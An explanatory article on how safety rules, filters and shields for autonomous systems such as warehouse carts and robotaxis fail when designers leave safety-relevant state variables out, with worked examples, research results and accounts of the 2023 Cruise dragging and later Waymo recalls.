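# Errors of Omission in Hand-Chosen Safety-Relevant State Variables

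## State variables, specifications and omissions

An automated system that acts in the physical world, such as a driverless car, an aircraft autopilot or a warehouse robot, works from a simplified description of its surroundings. Its designers choose a few things to describe, typically positions, speeds and types of object, and write safety rules or objectives in terms of them. An error of omission occurs when they leave out something that affects safety. The system can then always meet those rules or objectives, with all its equipment working, and still hurt someone.

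In control engineering, the *state* of a system is its condition, together with that of its surroundings, at one moment. A *state variable* is one quantity or category used to describe that state. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small vehicle on a race track with five state variables: two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. The mathematical model does not include the tyres, the weather or any person on the track.

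For example, a driverless cart that carries pallets around a warehouse might have a hand-chosen list of state variables: the cart's position and heading, and the position and type of each obstacle. The four obstacle types are rack, pallet, forklift and adult worker. The safety rule is "stay at least 0.5 m from every listed obstacle". Such a rule is a *specification*, a formal statement of what a system must do or avoid. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs for policymakers, uses the word for the task of conveying to a machine learning system what its designers want. It compares the difficulty of this task to the problem King Midas faced when he got exactly what he wished for.

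The cart's rule is a *constraint*: it divides states into permitted and forbidden ones. A specification can also be a *reward function*, a formula that scores each action in each state, say ten points for a delivered pallet and minus one for every second on the way. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, designers often use both. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, write the standard problem as

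maximise the expected total of R(s, a), keeping the expected total of C(s, a) ≤ d,

where s is the state, a the action, R the reward, C a cost for unsafe behaviour and d the limit on that cost. The same s goes into both functions, so a difference that s leaves out can change neither the reward nor the cost.

The cart also has a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action for safety and replaces any that fail the check with a backup action. Wang and colleagues break a filter into a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention scheme. The cart's monitor checks whether a proposed move would end within 0.5 m of a listed obstacle. If it would, the intervention scheme replaces the move with the fallback, which is braking.

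### Three omissions in one rule

A child wanders in from the customer area. The labelling software has no type for a child, so it doesn't add her to the list of obstacles that the rule covers. The cart stays more than 0.5 m from every listed obstacle but drives into her.

The rule also omits the cart's own speed. Braking at 2 m/s², the cart needs 0.25 m to stop from 1 m/s and 1 m to stop from 2 m/s. A cart heading straight for a rack 0.6 m away at 2 m/s therefore complies with the rule but has 0.4 m less than it needs to stop. For Wang and colleagues' race-track vehicle, the region from which it can stay on the track likewise shrinks inward as its speed rises, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn.

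The remaining gap is the interaction between load height and turn sharpness. The cart stays upright with a tall load on a straight run or a low load in a sharp turn, but a tall load in a sharp turn tips it over, perhaps onto a worker standing well outside the half-metre. Separate limits on height and sharpness would not necessarily prevent this, since the cart can tip over while both are within their limits. It therefore makes sense to treat the combination as a variable in its own right.

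### What counts as an error of omission

An *error of omission* is a failure of a specification that happens because the specification leaves out a variable affecting safety, not because the system mismeasures or misweights a listed variable. To tell these cases apart, suppose the sensors measure every listed variable perfectly, the designers have chosen the best possible numbers for the rule, and all the hardware works. The error is one of omission if the system can still satisfy the specification and cause the harm, and if adding some variable would let the designers write a rule that prevents it.

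Other faults can cause the same collision. A weight may be wrong. If the designers penalize scraping a worker's boot by one point and a late delivery by fifty, the scrape is on the list but carries too small a penalty. A noisy sensor may report a gap of 0.6 m when the true gap is 0.4 m. A threshold may be wrong, as when a cart that always travels at one speed needs 0.8 m to stop and the rule allows only 0.5 m. A component may also fail. For example, the filter may trigger the brake at the right moment when the brake line has burst. Engineers can fix all of these faults by changing a number or a part, without adding anything to the list.

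It is not always clear whether a rule has the wrong threshold or is missing a quantity. Raising the threshold from 0.5 m to 3 m would keep the cart from hitting a rack at any speed it is likely to reach, even though the rule would still not include speed. But a cart that stays 3 m from every rack cannot go down an aisle. Designers can often compensate for a missing quantity with a wide margin, but this makes the system less useful. If no safe margin lets the cart do its work, the fault is in the list of variables. No margin protects the child, because the rule does not apply to her. An omission is dangerous only when it makes a safe state and an unsafe one look the same, which leaving out the colour of the pallets does not do.

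### Where a variable can be absent

To affect a decision, a variable has to get through the sensors, the model of the world that the software builds from them, and the rule or objective itself. It can drop out at any of these points. The cart has no instrument that measures the height of its load, so that variable is absent from the sensors. The child is there in the camera image, and disappears when the software turns pixels into a list of four obstacle types, which puts the omission in the model. Speed survives longest. The wheel sensors report it and the navigation software uses it to predict arrival times, but the safety rule refers only to distance. (The pairing is particular to this cart. One without a camera would lose the child at the sensors.)

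*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar) attributes unwanted side effects to this kind of gap, in which an agent's actions affect aspects of the environment that its model and objective leave out. Its main example is an autonomous vehicle that has been carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians but drives through puddles without slowing and splashes people nearby. The paper also distinguishes observing an effect from recognising it as undesirable. A robot may detect that it has scratched a wall and keep scratching because its objective does not penalise scratches, a problem that better sensors would not fix.

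The repair depends on where the gap is. Adding speed requires a software change, since the number is already available, while adding load height requires new hardware. Sometimes history can replace the missing variable. Two successive positions of the cart, with the time between them, give its speed. Low and Kumar note that when the state description is incomplete, safety may depend on the whole sequence of states and actions and not just on the current one, so they train a neural network with a memory on sequences labelled safe or unsafe. This works if the history contains some information about what is missing and if somebody can label the sequences. A record of positions on straight runs contains no information about the height of the load.

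### Known and unknown unknowns

Thomas Dietterich's *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017) uses *known unknowns* for uncertain aspects of the world that a system can reason about explicitly, and *unknown unknowns* for aspects that its models do not capture. Floor grip can be a known unknown for the cart. If grip is on the list with a range of possible values, the designers can plan for the slippery end of the range or weight the values by probability, even though nobody knows today's value. They cannot do this for the child, for whom they have no range or probability. Dietterich also distinguishes unknown unknowns from model errors, which concern things the model includes but represents incorrectly.

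*Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (2014) draws the distinction in a more practical way, counting an event as a known unknown only if the designers expected it and wrote software to handle it. In a robot car race, an extra car that joins after the start is a known unknown if the program has a provision for adding cars. The paper also proposes a warning sign for unknown unknowns, which is that none of the situations the designers modelled fits the current observations with more than a minimal probability. This sign would catch some surprises but not the child, because once the software has dropped her from the obstacle list, the remaining entries look ordinary.

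Designers also cannot easily estimate how much they have missed. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that people who lack half of the key variables cannot tell that they lack half, and that even if they knew, they could not correct for it by discounting their conclusions, because the missing variables interact with the listed ones. Another line of work lets the list grow during learning. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025), an agent that encounters a state outside its current awareness adds the state and gives it a deliberately uninformative starting value. For problems with finitely many states and actions, its guaranteed learning speed is competitive with that of methods that never face unknown states. However, the agent can add a state only after encountering it, and a cart may first encounter a missing state in an accident.

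### Why designers keep the list short

A model cannot list everything, and Dietterich cites two old problems in artificial intelligence that explain why. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. For example, starting a car engine requires fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but also that there is no potato in the tail pipe. The *ramification problem* is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action. He adds that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible, because the error rate of a learned model grows roughly with its complexity divided by the amount of training data, so each extra variable requires more data to keep the error rate from rising.

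Short lists are also easy to understand. A warehouse manager can read the cart's rule, disagree with it, and ask what happens if a child gets in. In one test environment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the whole safety property is to minimise the probability of reaching a state labelled "AgentLava", so a reader can easily see that it covers only lava. However, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) observe in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the safety components formal methods generate from such properties are often as hard to interpret as the learned systems they guard.

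Then there is verification, and what it costs. To prove the cart safe, an engineer has to show that from every state in some safe region the cart can remain in that region. One standard method lays a grid over the possible states and computes a safety value for each cell. With 100 points per variable, n variables give 100ⁿ cells:

| Variables in the cart's grid | Cells |
|---|---|
| Position (two coordinates) and heading | 1 million |
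| The same, plus speed | 100 million |
| The same, plus load height | 10 billion |
| The same, plus sharpness of turn | 1 trillion |

Repairing two of the cart's three omissions multiplies the computation by a million. At eight bytes per cell, the six-variable grid takes up 8 terabytes. With fixed computing resources, adding a variable means using a coarser grid for the existing ones. Wang and colleagues limited the grid's size by using few points for speed and turn rate, but their five-variable vehicle still took about 159 million cells. They give six variables as the practical limit on standard hardware. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026), the computation for one six-variable vehicle ran for more than 115 hours on a deliberately coarsened grid, and the resulting controller crashed because interpolation between the grid points was too imprecise.

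This explosion comes from using a grid, and other methods avoid it. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) applies random sampling to a pursuit game among fifteen rockets, with 45 state variables. The method uses 7.2 megabytes per iteration, whereas a grid would need about 10⁹⁰ cells. The experiment demonstrates scalability but not certified accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe methods based on geometric sets, whose computing requirements can grow much more slowly than a grid's. However, these methods check one given controller instead of finding the largest safe region, and their approximation errors can build up over time. The computational argument has therefore weakened considerably for approximate answers, but less so for proofs.

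Dietterich himself, however, thinks AI systems should consider as many variables as possible to detect anomalies and unknown side effects of their actions, according to a project description in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*. A long list is compatible with a short one if they serve different purposes. For example, a cart could monitor a hundred variables for anomalies and still have its braking rule proved over five.

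### Shielding

Shielding, a reinforcement learning technique, keeps the list of state variables short by design. A *shield* is a safety filter that designers compute in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the computation as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. The algorithm finds every state from which the system can avoid harm forever, and the shield blocks any action that might lead out of that set.

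Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Its inlet valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. A learning system tries to save energy without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield ignores the heater and works from the water level and the valve, and the whole game has 602 states. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and at up to 2 litres per second with nothing flowing out, the tank could fill to the brim. Water temperature does not appear anywhere, so the shield would not protect against scalding if that were a hazard.

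Designers reduce the computation needed to build a shield by discarding parts of the state. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that this computation does not depend on parts of the state that are irrelevant to the safety specification. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the step as a function that maps each full state to a smaller abstract one, and its shield uses only the abstract state. For a delivery drone, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, suggest dropping temperature and the location of the goal. Temperature can affect safety, however, because cold shortens the battery's life and the drone may be over a busy street when the battery runs out. Somebody has to judge which variables are relevant before the computation starts, and it is an open question whether using a description that a neural network learns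 from sensor data removes the need for that judgement.

Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model, and that if the model fails to capture a safety-relevant aspect, the shield cannot prevent the harm. Nor can a shield ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. The limit is part of the mathematics of Alshiekh and colleagues' game, in which the system wins automatically if the environment ever behaves in a way the model rules out, since the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the model. They call the resulting position a "paradise state".

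## When leaving out a variable makes safe and unsafe states look the same

A short mathematical test can tell a harmful omission, such as the child, from a harmless one, such as the colour of the pallets.

The map Φ takes a complete true state x and keeps only the listed variables. For the cart, Φ(x) consists of the cart's position and heading, and the position and type of each listed obstacle. The *fiber* of a value z is the set of all true states that Φ maps to z. One of the cart's fibers contains every situation in which the cart stands at the end of a certain aisle, facing down it, with no rack, pallet, forklift or adult worker in the way. In this fiber, z is the same whether the aisle is empty or has a child in it.

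Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, call a fiber *contaminated* for an action if the action is safe in one of the fiber's states and unsafe in another. The aisle fiber is contaminated for "drive forward" but not for "stay put", which is safe with or without the child. If the fiber's states differed only in the colour of the pallets, the fiber would not be contaminated for any action.

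A rule that uses only the listed variables is a function r(z, u) that returns "accept" or "refuse" for each value z of those variables and each action u. The empty aisle and the aisle with the child have the same z, so r returns the same answer for both. "Accept" is wrong when the child is there and "refuse" is wrong when she isn't, so every such rule is wrong on at least one member of a contaminated fiber. This is true whether the rule is a hand-written threshold or a large neural network, and more training data does not change it.

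The converse also holds. If no fiber is contaminated for any available action, each action has a single correct verdict on each fiber, and a rule that looks up those verdicts in a table is always correct. Designers can therefore safely drop a variable if no fiber is contaminated without it. Whether they can do so depends on which states can occur and which actions are available. A cart that works behind a locked gate may not need a type for children, but it will need one if the warehouse removes the gate.

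Mootz and colleagues also point out that if two states produce identical sensor readings, no software can tell them apart. A better encoder, which turns sensor readings into a state description, could therefore recover the child but not the load height.

Supervisory control theory, which dates from the 1980s, has a similar, older condition. In this theory, a supervisor watches events in a plant and disables some of the events that could come next. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, restate Lin and Wonham's *observability* requirement: when two histories look the same to the supervisor, the same decision to enable or disable an event must be right for both. A supervisor that permits exactly the desired behaviour exists if and only if that behaviour is observable and the supervisor never has to disable an event outside its control. Because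 the condition compares whole histories, a variable that the supervisor can work out from past events does not count as missing.

### Choosing one action for a whole fiber

A fiber is contaminated if it contains two states where the same action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. A controller that has to choose an action needs one that is safe in every state in the fiber, and checking states two at a time can miss that no such action exists, as Li and Shen (2026) show in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*. Suppose the cart reaches a junction with three exits, cannot stop, and has an unlisted obstacle in one of the exits. For any two possible positions of the obstacle, some exit is clear in both cases, but no exit is clear in all three. Choosing at random gives a one-in-three chance of a collision, and no other strategy has a better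 worst case. Li and Shen prove that with m options, detecting a conflict may require checking m states together, but never more.

If the cart can stop at the junction, stopping is safe in every state that looks the same to the controller, so leaving out the variable leads to lost deliveries instead of injuries. Li and Shen found a similar tradeoff in a controller that chooses whether a small language model should help, refuse or ask for clarification. The controller's input included two on/off features of the model's internal activity, which were identical for a harmless request about an accessible meeting and a request for fabricated documents. Human raters scored responses from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Helping with the meeting scored 0 and refusing the fabrication scored 0.1, for an average of 0.05. A rule based only on the two features has to make the same choice for both requests, and the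 best such choice, refusing, averaged 0.3125. Li and Shen picked this pair afterwards as an illustration, but over 96 states the best possible rule based on the two features averaged about 0.11 worse than the best rule with full information.

They also separate this loss from the losses caused by restricting the controller to simple rules and by training it imperfectly. Poor performance alone is therefore not evidence of a missing variable.

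### Enough for the task but not for safety

Reinforcement learning has its own standard for a complete state description. A description has the *Markov property* if the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, so that knowing the earlier history would not improve the prediction. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the part about states as

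p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = p(sₜ₊₁ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ).

Merging states can destroy the Markov property. In an example from *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026), an agent starts in state 1, where action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3 with no reward, but from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. If a designer merges 2a and 2b, the result of action a in the merged state depends on which action the agent took in state 1. State descriptions learned by neural networks can have the same defect, because nothing guarantees that they preserve the Markov property (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

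Whether a list of variables has the Markov property doesn't settle whether it has contaminated fibers. If states 3 and 4 are both harmless, merging 2a and 2b makes rewards harder to predict without making anything less safe. A list can also have the Markov property but omit a variable that safety depends on. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) simulates a cart that balances a pole while moving along a track extending 2 m to either side of the centre. The list contains only the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Without friction, these two variables and the force on the cart determine how the pole moves next, so the list has the Markov property. But safety means keeping the cart on the track. Two runs started with the pole at the same tilt, one with the cart at rest in the centre and the other with the cart 1.5 m out, moving at 0.5 m/s. The listed variables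 had identical histories in both runs, and a monitor that looked for errors in predicting them would have found none. Yet the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8 seconds.

*State abstraction* is the reinforcement-learning name for grouping true states into fewer abstract ones, which is what Φ does. It is usually meant to make a problem smaller without making the best solution worse. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that has to reach the far end of a wide hallway. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect the best route, so the designer can drop that coordinate. If people were sitting along the left wall with their feet out, and the reward counted only progress towards the exit, dropping the coordinate would still not reduce the reward the agent could earn, but it would make a clear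 path look the same as one that runs over people's feet.

The thesis describes five standard criteria for grouping states. The strictest requires grouped states to have the same rewards and the same transitions between groups, while the loosest requires only that they share the same best action. Four of the five guarantee that grouping preserves an optimal policy. All five depend on rewards, or on values and best actions calculated from rewards, so the guarantee covers a harm only if the reward accounts for it.

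Some learning methods deliberately discard such information. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a network to keep only what predicts rewards and its own next state. They tested it on a simulated robot arm lifting a cube in front of images of real rooms. Among the situations that the network represented most similarly, only 8% shared the same room, compared with 41% for a standard method that learns by reconstructing images. Discarding the room is desirable for lifting a cube, but the network could also discard a person standing in the room if the reward did not depend on them. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that information discarded for one task may be essential for another, and that the network must relearn its representation when the reward changes.

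### How far safety can fall within a fiber

Some omissions are small enough to cover with a margin. To measure the margin, let h(x) be a safety score that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. On each fiber, choose one reference state x_z. *Latent Safety Filters* defines the *fiber defect* as

D(z) = the largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all reachable states x in the fiber of z.

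D(z) measures how far a state's true score can fall below the reference state's when both have the same values z for the listed variables. Suppose a filter calculates a score φ(z) from those variables, and φ(z) is never higher than the reference state's true score. Then every state in the fiber has a true score of at least φ(z) − D(z). If the filter also relies on an imperfect model of how z changes over time, it needs a second margin for the model's errors.

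The paper's example has one listed variable, x₁, and one hidden variable, x₂. The true score is h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, but the filter uses φ = 1 − x₁. In the runs, x₁ stays at 0.5, so the filter's score is always 0.5. Meanwhile, x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and moves towards 0.5/a, where a sets how strongly x₂ settles.

- With a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, so h never falls below 0.1. Taking x₂ = 0 as the reference state gives a fiber defect of 0.4.
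- With a = 0.5, x₂ approaches 1 and h falls towards zero.
- With a at zero or below, x₂ can grow without limit and the defect is infinite.

The filter's score is 0.5 in every case. No margin is large enough when the hidden variable has no detectable effect on the listed ones, keeps growing, and makes the system steadily less safe as it grows. If it did have a detectable effect, software could estimate it from how the listed variables change. If the harm levelled off, a large enough fixed margin would cover it, though that margin might forbid most useful actions.

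The group also trained 60 small neural encoders on the cart and pole, requiring half of them to preserve the cart's position. This reduced the median estimated fiber defect from 0.803 to 0.032. That half had slightly higher error on average in predicting the encoders' own outputs, so prediction accuracy did not show which encoders had kept the safety-relevant information. All but one of the 60 kept the cart on the track in testing, so the two halves differed in how much safety the estimates could support rather than in how the carts behaved.

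### Accepting hazards or refusing safe actions

Calculating the fiber defect requires the true state and a safety score, which a robot's logs often lack. Mootz and colleagues replace the defect with a count of logged actions, each labelled by its outcome. They call an action a *hazard* if harm follows even when the backup action takes over immediately. They sort the log into *cells* of similar state descriptions and similar actions. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard.

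Suppose the warehouse cart has logged 1,000 safe actions and 100 hazards:

| Listed state and action | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing listed ahead, drive forward | 600 | 2 |
| Nothing listed ahead, brake | 100 | 0 |
| Pallet close ahead, drive forward | 50 | 98 |
| Pallet close ahead, brake | 250 | 0 |

In both hazards in the top row, a child was in the aisle, which is not a variable on the list. In the third row, the outcome depended on the cart's speed, which is also not on the list. The two rows that contain hazards also contain 650 safe actions, so the overlap is 650/1,000, or 65%.

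The overlap is also the smallest share of safe actions that a filter must refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the logged hazards. The proof is short:

1. The filter cannot accept part of a cell, so to avoid every hazard it must refuse every cell that contains one.
2. It therefore refuses all the safe actions in those cells, whose share of all safe actions is by definition the overlap.
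3. A filter that refuses those cells and accepts all the others refuses exactly this share, so the minimum is achievable.

The designers could instead let the cart drive forward whenever nothing is listed ahead. The filter would then refuse only 5% of safe actions and accept 2% of hazards, which are the two collisions with a child. If the designers added a type for children, the top row would split into one cell with 600 safe actions and another with two hazards. The overlap would fall to 5%, and the filter could refuse the two hazards while still allowing all 600 safe actions.

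### The block in the maze

Mootz and colleagues tested this trade-off in a simulated U-shaped maze with seven open squares, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. In each episode, they placed a block in a random square. The system received the ball's position and velocity and two consecutive camera images. Only the images contained information about the block. Each action was a series of five pushes. If the filter refused an action, the ball braked. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and about 17% of the logged actions were hazards.

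They compared three encoders, each of which produced a *latent state*, a compressed description learned from the sensor data:

- The **planner's encoder** belonged to a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what will happen next. Its training did not use safety labels.
- The **jointly trained encoder** had the same design, but its training also rewarded predicting the safety labels.
- The **separate safety encoder** learned only from safety labels and produced just 20 numbers, compared with 192 for each of the others.

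They trained the same small classifier on each latent state to give every proposed action a danger score. The filter refused actions that scored at or above a threshold. They set this threshold using *conformal calibration*, which chooses it from the scores of hazards set aside for the purpose. They took one hazard from each of 598 episodes and used the 11th-lowest score as the threshold. A new hazard drawn in the same way then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through.

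To test whether each encoder had kept information about the block, they also built 600 pairs of scenes. The two scenes in each pair had the same ball, velocity and action. They differed only in the block's position, which made the action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

| | Planner's encoder | Jointly trained encoder | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
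| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| All hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The planner's encoder had discarded the block, even though it was in the camera images. Its latent states for the two scenes in each pair were almost identical, and its filter always gave both scenes the same verdict. It refused both in 484 pairs, rejecting a safe action each time, and accepted both in 116, allowing a hazard each time. This is exactly one mistake per pair, as the result on contaminated fibers predicts. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped only a little.

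The overlaps are less clear-cut than the scene pairs because they depend on how finely the latent states are grouped. The main results use 100 groups. With 200, the overlaps fell to about 0.85, 0.80 and 0.37. No two logged moments have exactly the same latent state, so with small enough groups every overlap would be zero. The separate encoder had by far the lowest overlap with 50, 100 and 200 groups, but the order of the other two changed.

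A trained filter can also refuse safe actions for reasons other than missing information. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same classifier the full true state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. The encoder's output cannot contain more information than the full state, so the form of the input evidently matters too. The difference narrowed as they allowed more misses, and at a 20% miss rate all three filters refused about 4% of safe actions.

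Finally, they ran the planner with no filter and with each of the three filters. With no filter, it reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. With the separate encoder's filter, it also reached 72% of the goals, and wall collisions fell to 6% and block collisions to 1%. The filters on the other two encoders also prevented most collisions, but largely by stopping the ball, and the planner reached only 39% and 32% of the goals. These results come from one simulated environment and one world model, so they don't establish that a separate encoder is generally the best design.

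### How an average error rate hides an omission

The filter on the planner's encoder met its target by accepting only 1.8% of all hazards, but it accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, more than eight times the overall rate. Judging by these two rates, block hazards made up at most about an eighth of the total, and the filter avoided walls well enough to keep the average low. Someone who checked only the overall rate would have no reason to suspect that the block was missing.

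The calibration worked as intended, because it limits the average over all hazards, with no guarantee for any particular kind. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the general problem that a method can meet its target overall while systematically missing it in one group and exceeding it in another. Li and Shen make the related point that rare states can rule out a guarantee that covers every state while adding little to the average loss.

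One remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) explains that this works for groups specified in advance, but that a guarantee for every possible group is impossible without assumptions about the data's distribution. Designers could therefore calibrate separately for the hazards the block causes only if they had thought of the block.

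They could instead make the overall target much stricter, which protects any group that is not too small, even one that nobody has named. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) shows that guaranteeing 95% coverage in any group that makes up at least a tenth of the data requires 99.5% coverage overall, which generally makes prediction intervals extremely wide. If the block caused a tenth of the hazards in the maze, keeping its miss rate at or below 2% in this way would require an overall limit of 0.2%. At that limit, the filter on the planner's encoder refused 67% of safe actions, compared with 28% for the filter on the separate encoder.

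None of these measures can detect a harm that the labels leave out. If the people labelling the maze data had recorded only collisions with walls, every action that hit only the block would have been labelled safe. The overlap would then not reflect the block, and training would not have pushed the separate encoder to keep information about it. Mootz and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem, because they trained all their encoders and classifiers on an earlier set of labels that did not count contacts during the five pushes, and corrected the labels only for the evaluation.

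## Missing objects and categories

Many safety rules, such as "stay 0.5 m from every pallet" or "stop for every pedestrian", refer to objects by type. Before software can apply such a rule, it has to divide the scene into objects and give each one a type from the designers' list. The rule protects only the objects recorded in that step, so it does not protect the child in the warehouse, who has no entry.

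A type can also be on the list but cover only the places and postures that the designers expected. Suppose the cart's software defines an adult worker as an upright figure between 1.4 and 2.1 m tall. A worker who kneels to pick up a dropped box does not fit the definition. This is an omission, because even perfect measurements would not make the kneeling worker fit. It would be a perception error if the definition covered adults in any posture and the software mislabelled the worker. A definition can also leave out places. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

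Designers can add a catch-all type such as "other" so that every object gets a type. How much this protects people depends on how the system treats that type. If the cart treats "other" as fixed clutter that it may pass at 0.5 m, it will also pass a child classed as "other" at that distance, and she may step in front of it. If it treats "other" as a person who could move in any direction, it is safer but also stops for stray packaging. A catch-all also covers only what the software detects as an object, which may not include smoke, floodwater or a closed lane.

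### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped, then almost immediately moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging.

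Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) filed a redacted copy of the analysis with a state regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined it with a law firm's report on the same events into a single timeline, and recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. The main events were:

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
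|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The taxi's software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
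| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The software was tracking both the Nissan and the woman and compared their predicted paths with the taxi's own, but it omitted the possibility that they might collide with each other. Exponent calculated that a brake command issued when she landed in the lane would have just avoided her, and the Nissan had hit her two seconds earlier. Exponent nevertheless doubts that the taxi could have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision, while Koopman argues that it had enough time.

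By the time the taxi braked, its software no longer classified the woman as a pedestrian, but it had detected something in the space ahead and treated it as a possible vulnerable road user. After a collision, the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, and this catch-all worked well. Exponent therefore concludes that the software's failure to keep classifying the woman as a pedestrian did not contribute to the dragging.

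An error in the woman's recorded position did contribute. The software classified the impact using its record of where nearby objects had been just before contact. At that range the taxi's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar (laser range sensors), and the recorded position did not match her real one. The software classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to respond to a side impact by stopping in the outermost lane, whereas an emergency stop would have kept the taxi where it was. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not register the spot as a valid stopping place and drove forward, reaching 7.7 mph.

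The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, so it had no object representing a person under the car. The taxi stopped because her body was holding back a wheel, and the mismatch in wheel speeds put the system into a degraded mode. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

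If the software had measured her position perfectly, it would presumably have made an emergency stop, so by the test for omissions the dragging began as a perception error, compounded by a map error. But Koopman points out that the software did not use its recent evidence that a person had been hit nearby and had then disappeared. He recommends that no vehicle move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be underneath it. This would add a variable for whether a person's whereabouts are unknown, and would have kept the taxi still despite the faulty position. It is hard to tell from the redacted analysis whether Cruise's software could represent someone under the car.

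Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise wrote that the unwanted pullover could follow a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Pedestrians were on the list, but the system could not reliably handle one in that position.

### Gates, school buses and closed lanes

Later recalls give a wider sample, but manufacturers write the reports themselves and describe causes only briefly. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, after reports that included collisions with gates and chains. A year later, Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) records 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, with no injuries.

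The report attributes these collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, which could describe several faults. The software may have had no category for a chain across a driveway, which would be an omission. It may have had the category but failed to detect a thin chain, which would be a perception error. Or it may have detected the chain and treated it as harmless.

In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars stopped for school buses that had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out, then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and reports 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The software grouped school buses with public buses as "priority vehicles", which the car should not hold up. After an update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users,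 it sometimes classified the waiting car as being in a priority vehicle's way, and the car moved off to clear the path.

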